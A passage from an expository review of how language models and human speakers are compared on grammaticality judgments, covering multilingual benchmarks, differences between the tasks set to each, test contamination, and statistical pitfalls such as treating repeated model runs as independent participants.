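An unrelated image reduced InternVL3-1B's correlation from 0.66 to 0.16 when the model gave ratings, but only from 0.72 to 0.70 when the researchers used its probabilities. The image seems to have interfered more with the model's ability to rate sentences than with its predictions about them. GPT-4o's ratings covered a narrower range with the image but stayed in much the same order, so its correlation hardly changed.

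### Languages with judgments from speakers

In the Romanian study, 260 native speakers, mostly university students, chose the more natural sentence in each pair. Between 50 and 56 people judged each item, and they chose the intended sentence 96% of the time. Popa and colleagues compared these choices with those of four existing models, using SLOR to score the sentences. RoGPT2 and RoBERT are Romanian models, while EuroLLM-9B and Salamandra-7B are larger and multilingual. The first column of results covers the items that people judged, the second 5,942 additional pairs, and the third Romanian pairs from MultiBLiMP, a separate benchmark of grammatical agreement.

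| Judge | Main experiments | Additional pairs | MultiBLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | – | – |
| RoBERT | 92% | 95% | 98% |
| RoGPT2 | 90% | 94% | 95% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 82% | 91% | 96% |
| Salamandra-7B | 82% | 90% | 94% |

The gap between people and models on the main items ranged from 4 percentage points for RoBERT to 14 for the multilingual models. EuroLLM did nearly as well as RoBERT on agreement in MultiBLiMP but scored 10 points lower on the broader set, which includes constructions that English lacks, such as marking some direct objects with the word *pe*. A good score on agreement is therefore not reliable evidence that a multilingual model knows the rest of a language's grammar well.

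Pairs of Romanian speakers chose the same sentence 93.1% of the time. RoBERT agreed with a speaker's choice 89.8% of the time and EuroLLM 80.6%. A model could exceed the 93.1% agreement between speakers. If it always chose the intended sentence, it would agree with individual speakers about 96% of the time, because it would avoid their occasional departures from the majority.

In Turkish, EuroLLM and BERTurk both preferred the good sentence in about 94% of pairs. Başar and colleagues also checked whether the contrasts that were larger for people were larger for the models. Only BERTurk's probabilities correlated significantly with people's ratings (0.65). With SLOR, BERTurk's correlation was 0.56, while the other models' correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.45 and were not significant. But the test had only 16 phenomena, so a correlation had to be about 0.5 to reach significance, and the other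 models may also have followed people's ratings to some extent. BERTurk might also have had an advantage because the researchers used it to suggest words for the test sentences.

Turkish allows all six orders of subject, object and verb, so it can help test whether a model has learned a rule or just a common pattern. The verb in *Bu şarkıya bayılıyorum* ("I love this song") requires the ending *-ya* on *şarkı* ("song"), whatever the order. In every order, at least 29 of the 30 speakers rated sentences with the correct ending higher on average. EuroLLM's accuracy fell from 97% in the usual order to 81% in object-subject-verb order. BERTurk stayed at 96% or above on these sentences but fell to 74% on sentences with two objects in the rarest order. The speaker and model figures are not directly comparable, because a speaker can get one pair wrong and still rate the good sentences higher on average.

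Suijkerbuijk and colleagues published BLiMP-NL, a Dutch minimal-pair benchmark, in 2025, with native speakers' ratings of single sentences on a 7-point scale. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used 756 of its pairs, from 84 types of contrast, to study what happens when language models decide which test items are valid. The validating models rejected some pairs in which native speakers preferred the sentence meant to be grammatical. Removing those pairs raised the average accuracy of ten language models, though by less than in English and French. Filtering the Dutch pairs by people's judgments instead gave almost the same average, so the average would not show that a filter had removed valid pairs on which models and speakers disagreed.

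There is less evidence from Chinese. Hu and colleagues found in 2025 that differences in probability correlate with differences in people's ratings, but the correlation is based on only 213 pairs.

### Benchmarks scored against linguists' labels

Many more languages have benchmarks that compare models only with the intended answer. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) covers agreement in 101 languages, using pairs its developers derived from grammatically annotated sentences. Popa and colleagues note that no native speakers had validated the Romanian part.

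Other benchmarks use people to check the labels. For the original English benchmark, *BLiMP* (2019), 20 people judged each of five pairs from every type of contrast. The majority agreed with the label for 96.4% of these pairs, but individual judgments agreed only 88.6% of the time. Twenty native speakers with a background in linguistics checked *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian benchmark of 45,000 pairs. Adeeba, Dillon and colleagues report 96.1% agreement between the people who validated the 5,696 pairs in their Urdu benchmark, *UrBLiMP*.

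These checks make the labels more trustworthy, but a model's score still measures only agreement with the labels. It does not show whether the model is uncertain about the same sentences as speakers are, or ranks errors by severity as they do.

### How far do results from English extend?

The amount of text available in a language only partly predicts how well a model will do. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) asked people and three commercial models questions about short scenarios in 12 languages. The study tested comprehension, so it is only indirect evidence about grammaticality judgments.

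People's estimated accuracy was between 94% and 98% in every language, while the models' accuracy varied much more. GPT-4o reached 92% in Catalan but only 82% in English, even though far more English text is available. In Japanese, the three models scored between 51% and 59%, compared with 98% for people. Accuracy tended to be higher in languages whose vocabulary was closer to Spanish. The number of speakers mattered more for languages that do not use the Latin alphabet. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, scored 73% in Chinese and 93% in Italian.

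A model's results in English therefore poorly predict how it will do in Turkish or Japanese, and even a good score in one of those languages may come from a few easy constructions. The existing comparisons also provide little evidence about the best current models, because the largest model in the Turkish study had 12 billion parameters and the largest in the Romanian one had 9 billion.

Popa and colleagues used a leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, to help generate 6,000 additional Romanian pairs, and annotators accepted 5,942 of them. This suggests that the strongest models have learned more Romanian grammar than the multilingual models' 82% indicates, although producing a valid contrast is a different task from judging one.

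## Do people and models receive the same task?

People did better than GPT-2 on long nested sentences, but they had practised for the test and GPT-2 had not. Many comparisons of people and models have a similar mismatch, which may be in the instructions, the form of the answer, the order of the options, or what each judge has already read. Any of these can change a score, and the change can look like a difference in grammatical ability.

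### Instructions and practice

In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four versions of GPT-2 without giving them instructions or examples. All four did worse than chance on the inner verb, such as *holds* in *The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red*, where the verb's singular subject, *man*, comes between two plural nouns.

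The human results came from an earlier experiment by Lakretz and others, reported in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). Each of 61 students judged 540 sentences over two sessions. The experimenters told them to look for errors of grammar or meaning, and each session began with 40 practice trials with the same sentence types as the main test but different words. After every trial, the students saw whether they had answered correctly, so a student who at first overlooked the inner verb had hundreds of chances to learn to check it.

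Other differences made the test harder for people. The students saw each word alone for a quarter of a second and had to notice a wrong verb, while GPT-2 only had to give the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. The sentences were also in different languages, Italian for the students and English for GPT-2.

Andrew Lampinen later gave models something closer to the students' practice. According to Lappin, Lampinen tested two versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 7 and 70 billion parameters, and included two or eight example sentences in the prompt. With two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The larger model beat people on almost every structure. Both improved significantly with eight examples. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, add that the models did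 well on sentences with deeper nesting than those given to people.

Chinchilla is larger than GPT-2, so a comparison between the two cannot show how much the examples helped. The improvement from two examples to eight is better evidence, because only the prompt changed. Lampinen also points out that two examples contain less information than the instructions people received, so he had not simply given the model an unfair advantage instead.

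Examples can show a model the task, but they can also give away the answer. In *Explain-then-Process*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick the better sentence in minimal pairs and tried several kinds of help. The English pairs were of BLiMP types on which GPT-4o had scored 90% or less. The table shows average accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the explanations in the last column.

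| Model | No help | Reasoning step by step | Three labelled pairs | Explanation of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.8% | 80.3% | 97.3% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 78.0% | 84.9% | 94.5% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku | 61.2% | 72.0% | 73.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.9% | 62.7% | 65.3% | 73.6% |

Adding three labelled pairs to the prompt raised the scores of the two strongest models by about 17 points, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did slightly worse with them. Scheinberg and colleagues warn that many pairs become solvable through surface similarity to the examples, so a higher score doesn't prove that the model already knew the rule. GPT-4o stayed at 75.8% when the prompt explained an unrelated rule, so lengthening the prompt was not enough to help it.

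The paper also reports that explanations helped the smaller models 12 to 13 points more than examples did. But the figures behind that claim match the results for explanations combined with step-by-step reasoning. Without the reasoning, Claude Haiku did slightly better in English with examples than with explanations.

The simplest remedy is to give people and models the same instructions and examples. A better design also tests both groups without examples. If examples help the models far more than people, part of the gap between their scores without examples came from the test. If the examples contain the construction under study, both groups may be learning the rule during the experiment. A second set of examples, drawn from other constructions, would help to distinguish learning the rule from learning the task.

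### A lack of ability or a limit of the test?

Firestone (2020) makes the general case for such adjustments in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Their poor motor control hides what they know. Firestone argues that a machine's failure can also have a superficial cause, and that a comparison is "species-fair" only if it allows for the limits of both people and machines.

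His evidence comes mainly from programs that recognise images. One approach is to give the program a limit of human vision. Changes too small for people to see can make a program mistake a cat for a dog, which seems to show that it sees very differently from people. But when researchers required the changes to fool programs fitted with a simulated retina, the altered cat looked doglike to people too.

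Another approach is to give people the same limits as the machine. Some programs that must choose from a fixed list of labels classify a meaningless pattern as a crossword puzzle. People required to choose from the same kind of list agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict. A grammar study could do this by testing people without practice or feedback.

Firestone also allows different tasks for different judges, as when psychologists reward children with stickers and adults with money. Measuring a model's probabilities while asking people for judgments follows this principle, but Leivada and colleagues call it a double standard.

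Firestone argues that adjusting a test can also confirm a difference, in reply to the worry that researchers could keep adjusting it until the machine passes and blame every failure on the test. Signing does not require a human vocal tract, so the lack of one could not explain why Nim, a chimpanzee, learned some signs from American Sign Language but never mastered its syntax. Nine image-recognition networks were at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, even though networks and people alike had only two possible answers, "same" and "different". On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. A gap that remains after such adjustments is better evidence of a missing ability, though researchers might still find a fairer test.

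Millière and Rathkopf offer a criterion for which demands a fair test may remove. They call a demand "auxiliary" if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability under study. If that ability is telling good sentences from bad, understanding the word "grammatical" is auxiliary, but remembering which noun goes with which verb is not, because agreement consists of that. The criterion does not settle every dispute, since someone who studies the ability to give judgments will not regard answering the question as auxiliary.

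People's accuracy on the same sentences is also a fairer target for models than 100%. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against expecting near-perfect accuracy from a model while excusing people's errors as lapses.

### The form of the answer

A person with two keys can only press one, whereas a model that replies in free text can hedge, refuse or change the subject, and the researcher has to decide what counts as a "yes". Restricting the reply to C or N helps, but that restriction was part of the change that removed davinci-003's yes-bias, so the reply format can affect the judgments.

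Some models cannot follow the task's format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a test of whether a model can track someone's false belief. On such a test, a base model that cannot answer in the required form may still assign a higher probability to the right completion. Counting its reply as a wrong judgment would confuse a failure to follow the format with a failure of judgment.

Rating scales may also need to be adapted for models. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025), people used a slider to rate how formal or careful the writing in a tweet was, while models were asked for a number from 0 to 100 and told to answer even if they were unsure. This produced nearly complete data, although a few models still gave some unusable replies. The two tasks are close but not identical, because a person can move a slider without thinking of a number, while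 a model that has to write one may favor round values. Forcing an answer also hides uncertainty, so it is fair only if people had no "don't know" option either.

Task formats also differ in how much time they allow for thinking. The students in the nested-sentence experiment had at most 1.5 seconds to choose a label once it appeared. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering is doing something quite different. In the table above, reasoning helped GPT-4o and Claude Haiku but made GPT-3.5 Turbo worse.

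Reasoning can mislead a model, as it did when Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to choose between *Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes* and *A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes*. The first is correct because *only* applies to the whole phrase and so permits *ever*. Claude paraphrased both sentences, judged both grammatical and chose the second as clearer. Scheinberg and colleagues suspect that the paraphrases hid the error. But Millière and Rathkopf point out that forbidding reasoning can hide an ability, because some problems require more steps than a model can complete before it produces its first word. Researchers should ask for the answer alone if they want to compare quick impressions, and should also test the model with reasoning if they want to know the best it can do.

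### The order of the options

GPT-3 changed its answer to the card problem when Binz and Schulz reordered the cards. More recent models can have order effects that people lack. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared people with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o on social judgments about members of different professions. Whether a man came first in the materials had no significant effect on people's judgments but clearly affected both models' judgments. The effect varied greatly by profession.

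Suppose a model picks the first sentence whenever it finds a pair difficult, and the experimenter puts the good sentence first in half of the pairs. The model will get about half of the difficult pairs right, so the bias will not show in its overall accuracy. But if each pair has a fixed order, the model will score 100% on some difficult pairs and 0% on others, purely because of their order. Qiu and colleagues put the better sentence on top in half of their pairs, which protects the overall accuracy but not necessarily the score for each pair. If ChatGPT favored one position, that preference could explain some of its extreme disagreements with people.

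Showing every pair in both orders corrects for most of a model's bias toward one answer. Scheinberg and colleagues ran each pair three times, with the good sentence first, then second, then in random order, and averaged the results. A model that always answers "A" would score about 50%. For any single pair, the random run gives one order twice the weight of the other, so using each order equally often would be better for comparing pairs. The nested-sentence experiment included a similar safeguard for people by randomly switching the sides on which the labels "correct" and "incorrect" appeared.

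### Wording and assigned roles

Small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the formatting of prompts without changing their meaning, and the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points. Formatting still affected accuracy with larger models, more examples in the prompt or instruction tuning. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so when models are compared on a single format, the choice of format can change which one seems better.

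These were not grammaticality tests, and the figure is a maximum for an older model. In Liu and Reiter's forced-choice experiment, three models from 2025 gave much the same results with three different prompts. This suggests that the choice of prompt matters little for similar prompts and tasks, but a study of another task still has to check whether its results depend on the prompt.

The usual remedy is to write several versions of the prompt in advance and report the results for all of them. The study of tweets used four, which differed slightly in phrasing, sentence length and line breaks. Choosing only the version on which the models did best would favor them, unless the researchers did the same for people.

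Qiu and colleagues told ChatGPT to act as a linguist but compared it with people who had answered as ordinary speakers. The role could lead a model to apply textbook rules or repeat published judgments, which would make its answers more like linguists' and less like laypeople's. Liu and Reiter found no consistent effect of this kind in newer models. Still, a model compared with laypeople should get the same instructions they did, and the linguist role is best kept as a second condition.

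Telling a model to play a role is also a poor substitute for other features of a human sample. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) tested the effect of telling models to play a native speaker, using requests for personal advice in 12 languages. The answers differed from those the models gave when they wrote in the language. The main differences were the same across three wordings of the role, but the size and statistical significance of the effects varied. Someone testing Turkish grammar should therefore not assume that an English prompt beginning "You are a native speaker of Turkish" is equivalent to a Turkish prompt.

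### Earlier sentences in view

People in acceptability experiments judge many sentences in a row, 50 each in the study of journal contrasts. They get used to the task, compare sentences and become tired. In an experiment in *Contextual modulation of language comprehension in a dynamic neural model* (2024), people's acceptability ratings fell slightly as the session went on. A model in a fresh session hasn't judged any earlier sentences.

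Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022), in *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, measured how much preceding text affects a model's judgements. They placed up to about 1,000 tokens before both sentences of a minimal pair and checked which sentence GPT-2 and five OPT models gave the higher probability. Unrelated Wikipedia text made almost no difference to accuracy. Grammatical sentences of the same type as the test pair raised it by up to 20 percentage points. Ungrammatical sentences of the same type lowered it, by more than 70 points for the largest model when they totalled over 700 tokens. Ungrammatical sentences of other types lowered it by up to 20 points.

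When a text repeats an error, the same error is more likely to come next, so the shift is reasonable for a program that predicts text, but it is a serious problem for a test of grammar. It also complicates Lampinen's result, because the nested examples may have helped Chinchilla both by clarifying the task and by making the correct pattern more probable.

Sinha and colleagues used extreme conditions, in which the earlier sentences were either all good or all bad. They also measured probabilities rather than asking for judgments. An ordinary list that mixes good and bad sentences would probably have a smaller effect, but a chat model would also see its own earlier answers, which could influence the next one.

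Qiu and colleagues started a new session for each sentence, which prevents these problems and makes a run less vulnerable to connection failures. But the model then has nothing to compare a sentence with, whereas a person who has seen 30 sentences knows roughly how bad the bad ones are. This difference matters most for ratings. Practice sentences, which ChatGPT received in magnitude estimation, provide some basis for comparison.

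Giving a model all 50 sentences in one session matches the human procedure better, but each answer then depends on the order of the list, and an early misunderstanding can affect every later answer. Researchers who use long sessions should shuffle the list for each one and check whether a sentence's position or the sentence before it predicts the answer. They could instead change the human procedure so that each person judges only one sentence, but collecting ten ratings for each of the 2,355 journal sentences would then take 23,550 people. With fewer people, they could shuffle the list for every participant and check whether the results change when only the first few answers count.

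### Had the model seen the sentences before?

A model trained on journals and textbooks could repeat a linguist's published judgment of a sentence without judging the sentence itself, and GPT-4 may have been trained on online copies of the Dentella sentences before it was tested on them. Ordinary participants are unlikely to have read the article a sentence came from.

Contamination ranges from exposure to information about a test to exposure to the test items with their labels (*WinoWhat*, 2025). It is common in other language tests. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) cites a study that searched a large collection of web text for exact copies of items from well-known benchmarks. The study found copies of under 2% to over 50% of the items, depending on the benchmark.

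Developers can search their training data for strings that also occur in a test. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words or word pieces. According to *WinoWhat*, this method requires access to all the training data and can miss reworded items. It is also badly suited to grammar tests, because their sentences are often too short to contain such a run, as with the seven-word *The key to the cabinets are rusty*.

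Outsiders have to look for signs of memorization in the model's answers. They can give it the start of an item and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Success is good evidence of exposure, especially for a long or unusual sentence, but failure does not prove that the item was absent from the training data. They can also remove the information needed to answer. *LingGym* (2025) tested models on questions based on grammar books for various languages. All the models scored above the 25% expected from guessing, even when given only the original sentences without the accompanying explanations. The researchers took this as evidence of possible contamination, but a model might also have learned something about the language from other texts or used clues in the answer options.

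Cai and colleagues reran their analyses without items that the original human studies had mentioned. Without *maluma* and *takete*, for example, ChatGPT still associated round-sounding words with round shapes. Their other results also mostly stayed the same. This check takes little work and removes the items most likely to be familiar, but the training data may still have included the remaining items, from an appendix or online archive, or a description of the effect itself. The equivalent for the journal contrasts would be to drop the published example and keep the versions that Sprouse and colleagues wrote with different words, but these have also been online for years.

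Researchers can keep test sentences out of a model's training data by writing them after training ends and not publishing them before the test. Jang and colleagues reduced the risk that models had seen their sentences by taking them from recent news and books. To check whether GPT-4 had memorised the Dentella sentences, researchers could write new ones for the same eight phenomena and have both GPT-4 and people judge the old and new sets. If GPT-4's accuracy fell more than people's on the new set, memory would be a likely explanation. People need to judge both sets because the new sentences might be harder. Even if GPT-4 were equally accurate on both, it might still have learned the pattern from published discussions of similar sentences.

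Researchers also can't assume that old items are always easier for models. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* notes that models don't consistently do better on contaminated items than on clean ones. A model may have seen a sentence in training without its label, or too rarely to remember it.

**Using rare or invented words.** In 1958 Jean Berko asked children for the plural of *wug*, a word they could not have memorised. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) reports a new version of the test, in which people and models had to complete the same phrase with one word. Its 30 invented words were made by changing the first consonant of real words. Researchers could adapt this idea to judgment tests by replacing the nouns in a published example with invented ones.

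But invented words are not always new to a model. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) examined 1,339 nonsense words that occurred in GPT-2's training text and found that 765 of them (57%) also appeared there in the plural. Researchers therefore need to make up new words instead of reusing well-known ones like *wug*.

A model may split an invented word such as *blickness* into familiar parts, and the ending *-ness* suggests a noun. To avoid such clues, *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) used artificial tags in place of words. This works best when researchers train the model themselves, because an already trained model may split an unfamiliar tag into pieces that appeared in its training data. People also use word endings as clues, so removing them only from the model's test would create a new mismatch. Unfamiliar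 words can also make any sentence sound worse, so people and models should both judge a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that contain the same invented words.

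## How should answers be sampled, scored and compared?

After people and models have done the same task, researchers must choose what to score the answers against, what to count as an independent judge, and which statistical claim to test. These choices can affect whether a model appears to do as well as people, better or worse.

### What counts as correct?

Dentella and colleagues scored both people and models against linguists' labels, so the 43% of people's answers that accepted sentences like *Gary still perhaps drives to work* counted as errors. Under this scoring, a model that always rejects such a sentence would be 100% accurate, while a model that accepts it in 43 of 100 runs would be only 57% accurate, even though it matches people's acceptance rate.

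Researchers can score a model's answers against labels, which measures accuracy, or against the distribution of people's answers, which measures resemblance. A simple measure of resemblance is the gap between the share of people who accept a sentence and the share of the model's answers that accept it, averaged over sentences. Accuracy matters more when the model checks example sentences for a linguist, and resemblance matters more when it stands in for experimental participants.

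Dentella and colleagues attribute people's departures from the labels to temporary causes such as fatigue and distraction. Hu and colleagues object that this does not fit the judgments of sentences with singular *themselves*, because one group of participants followed the labels while another accepted all of them. Tired people would be more likely to make scattered errors. The second group could have been lenient, but they were not pressing one key throughout, since the analysis kept only people who rejected *Red is new door the* every time. Each person judged only one phenomenon, so we cannot tell from the data whether the second group would also have accepted other kinds of error.

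When speakers divide into groups, researchers can compare a model with each person instead of with the average. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) did this for judgments of invented words, counting how often a model's answer matched each participant's. The score needs a human benchmark, because no answer can match everyone when people disagree. If 43% of people accept a sentence, a model that always rejects it matches 57% of them, while two randomly chosen people match each other 51% of the time (0.43² + 0.57²). So a model that always gives the majority answer can match people more often than they match each other.

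### Fifty runs are not fifty speakers

Qiu and colleagues ran ChatGPT 50 times on each item. Repeated runs of one model with the same prompt differ only in which tokens are sampled, whereas people differ in dialect, education and reading habits. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating such runs as independent participants inflates the effective sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow.

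Repeated runs of the same prompt may hardly differ. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) asked 108 people and Llama 3.3 to rate how able someone seemed from sentences containing *even* or *only*. They ran each prompt 20 times. People's ratings of the *only* sentences averaged 4.31 out of 5, while Llama gave every such sentence a 5 in every run. In *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025), four models rated the acceptability of conditional sentences five times each. The intraclass correlation between runs, which is 1 when they agree perfectly, ranged from 0.75 to 0.98.

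A standard formula shows how little repeated answers can add:

effective number of answers = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of answers to each sentence, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same sentence. Suppose a model judges eight sentences 50 times each, and ρ is 0.9 (an invented value). Each sentence contributes the equivalent of 50 / 45.1, or about 1.1, independent answers, so for a conclusion about sentences of that type, the 400 answers are worth about nine independent ones.

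Running a prompt more times produces a more precise estimate of how often the model gives a particular answer to it, but can't show whether the result would hold for another model, prompt or set of sentences.

### Temperature and the spread of answers

Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied, but it only adjusts the probabilities the model already assigns. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives a rating of 5 a probability of 99.9% and a rating of 4 the remaining 0.1%, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the chance of a 4 to only about 3%. Brousse and Radpour found that Llama's ratings stayed highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2.

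Researchers have also tried to choose a temperature at which a model's answers vary as much as people's. In *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), the best settings ranged from 0.4 for Claude 3 to 1.8 for GPT-4o, so no single temperature suits every model. Even at these settings, both models' answers had standard deviations below 0.6, compared with 1.16 for people's answers. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) compared three models with 100 people on word associations and found less variety in the models' answers at every temperature tested.

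Even if a model's ratings have the same overall spread as people's, they also have to vary on the same sentences. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, the items people disagreed about most were generally not the ones on which the models' ratings varied most. A matching spread also isn't evidence of resemblance if researchers tuned the temperature to produce it.

It is better to use one documented sampling setting, usually the developer's default, and check whether the results change at temperature 0. If a model's probabilities for the answers "yes" and "no" are available, researchers can read them directly instead of repeating runs.

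### Varying prompts and models

Prompts and models are more useful sources of variation than runs, because most conclusions are supposed to hold for more than one of them. Generalizability theory, which language testers use to plan how many examiners and tasks they need, estimates how much each source contributes. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies it to language models with a simulated example in which three models use four prompts to rate 120 requests written by learners of English. The reliability of the average rating is:

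G = S / [S + P/p + M/m + I/(pm) + R/(pmr)]

S is the variance due to real differences between the requests. P is the variance that arises because the ranking of the requests changes with the prompt, and M is the variance that arises because it changes with the model. I is the variance specific to combinations of prompt and model, and R is the variation between runs. The numbers of prompts, models and runs are p, m and r.

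In the example, S is 1.089, P is 0.052, M is 0.154, I is 0.072 and R is 0.108. One run with one prompt and one model has a reliability of 1.089 / 1.475, or 0.74. Five runs raise it only to 0.78, while four answers from two prompts and two models raise it to 0.88. Repeated runs of a single prompt and model agreed at 0.91 to 0.94, so a researcher who checked only the agreement between runs would greatly overestimate the reliability.

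Kishore chose the variances, so the example illustrates the calculation, not how real models behave. Differences between runs can matter more on difficult sentences, as they did in Burkert and colleagues' 30-language test. A pilot study with several prompts and runs can supply realistic values for the formula.

A study with many models can also treat each one as a participant. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on conditional sentences in four languages and compared them with 76 to 81 people per language. This avoids counting repeated runs of one model as separate people, but the models are not a random sample of any population. They included three Claude models and two Gemini 2.5 models, and models in the same family probably share much of their training. They also ranged from a small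 distilled version of BERT to GPT-5, so differences between them partly reflect ability, whereas native speakers often differ in dialect or style.

Averaging answers across models can also make them look closer to people's answers than any single model's are. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), models estimated how common a feature was within a category. Individual models' estimates correlated with people's averages at 0.38 to 0.85, while the averages for groups of models correlated at 0.79 to 0.87. Researchers should compare a group average with other averages, and a single model with a single person.

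Telling one model to play different people is not a substitute for either. In *Pseudowords as probes*, prompting models to answer as a native speaker of Italian had no significant effect on how often their answers matched those of Italian participants.

### Sentences as a sample

A linguist who tests eight sentences usually wants to draw a conclusion about a construction, so the sentences are a sample, just as the participants are. A mixed-effects model can account for this by giving each sentence its own baseline, called a random effect, and estimating how much the baselines vary.

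In Qiu and colleagues' 7-point rating task, each side of a contrast had eight sentences, and each sentence received 50 ratings. A t-test that treated the roughly 400 ratings on each side as independent found a significant preference for the sentence type linguists judge more acceptable in 139 of the 148 contrasts. Treating items as random effects reduced the number to 111.

Suppose, for example, that a model rates the better type 0.5 points higher on average, and the ratings of each type have a standard deviation of 1. With 400 ratings of each type, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07, so the difference is seven times its standard error. But if the differences within the eight matched pairs have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error based on pairs is 0.8 / √8, or 0.28. The difference is then only 1.8 times its standard error, and with eight pairs it must be about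 2.4 times its standard error to be significant. Reducing this standard error would take more sentences, since more runs would hardly change it.

The 28 contrasts that lost significance did not become disagreements with linguists. ChatGPT's average still favored the sentence type linguists prefer in 141 contrasts, but in 30 of these the evidence was borderline or too weak under the mixed model. Significant preferences for the supposedly worse type also fell from seven to two under this stricter test.

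The same change of test reduced the count for laypeople only slightly, from 133 to 129. Laypeople had given far fewer ratings per sentence than ChatGPT, so the t-test had exaggerated the precision of their results less. ChatGPT's preferences may also have varied more between sentences of the same type.

### When the typical pair and the average disagree

In the forced-choice task, ChatGPT did badly on a few pairs, which left its overall accuracy slightly below people's even though the mixed model estimated that it was more accurate. The results differ because overall accuracy covers the whole set, while the mixed model's estimate describes a typical pair. For example, if people choose correctly 92% of the time on each of ten pairs, and a language model is always right on nine and always wrong on the tenth, the language model does better on nine pairs but averages only 90%.

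The size of the mixed model's estimate should not be taken literally. The mixed model works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a correct choice divided by the chance of a wrong one. ChatGPT's estimate of 21.24 corresponds to odds of about 1.7 billion to one, which 50 runs per pair cannot establish. Log-odds have no upper limit, so when a language model answers correctly in every run on many pairs, the estimate depends heavily on the statistical assumptions. Converting the results back to percentages and averaging them over the pairs avoids this problem.

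Qiu and colleagues' comparisons of ChatGPT with people also included no random effect for individual people, although each person had answered many items. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), a study of illusions about time, used a more suitable statistical model. It gave each person and each language model a separate baseline, and it let people and language models vary by different amounts. It also gave items written from the same template a shared baseline, which could differ between people and language models.

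### Correlation, equal means and equal accuracy

A model can resemble people in one respect and not in others. The invented figures below show how often people and three models accept two good and two bad sentences.

| Judge | Good 1 | Good 2 | Bad 1 | Bad 2 | Correlation with people | Mean acceptance | Accuracy | Average gap from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 70% | 30% | 10% | – | 50% | 80% | – |
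| Model A | 100% | 90% | 70% | 60% | 1.00 | 80% | 65% | 30 points |
| Model B | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 0.00 | 50% | 50% | 35 points |
| Model C | 100% | 100% | 10% | 70% | 0.65 | 70% | 80% | 30 points |

Model A ranks the sentences exactly as people do but accepts far too many. Model B accepts as many sentences as people do overall, but its answers are unrelated to theirs. Model C is as accurate as people but makes different mistakes. Only the last column compares acceptance rates sentence by sentence, and none of the models does well on it.

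Converting ratings to z-scores can hide a difference like Model A's, because it gives every judge the same average. Researchers who want to know whether a model is more lenient than people have to compare the raw ratings. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) adds that comparing average scores requires evidence that the scale works the same way for models and people. A 5 from a model that never uses 1 or 7 may not mean the same as a 5 from a person.

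### Why a non-significant difference does not prove equivalence

A test result can be non-significant because there is no difference or because the data are too noisy to reveal one. In the study of rules, the standard deviation of Gemini Pro's answers was 0.695, about 40% below the 1.16 for people's answers, but the difference was not significant. This result doesn't show that Gemini varied as much as people did.

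Averages can also hide differences that cancel out. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* found no significant difference between people and the best model across several languages (p = 0.96). It then compared people and models within each language. In English, for example, one model got every invented word right, while people averaged 84.8%.

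To support a claim of equivalence, researchers need to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the true difference is probably smaller. A common method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the margin is 5 percentage points and the whole interval lies between −5 and 5, the data support equivalence within that margin. If the interval runs from −9 to 11, the result is inconclusive, even though an ordinary test would find no significant difference.

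By this standard, some null results are informative. The estimate for the Italian role prompt in the first experiment of *Pseudowords as probes* implies a 95% interval of roughly −1.5 to 0.9 percentage points, so the prompt probably had little effect on average. On Qiu and colleagues' 7-point scale, the estimated difference between people and ChatGPT on grammatical sentences was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval of −0.03 to 0.04. This is good evidence that the group averages were close after conversion to z-scores, but ChatGPT and people often rated individual sentences differently, as the correlation of 0.72 shows.

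### The human ceiling

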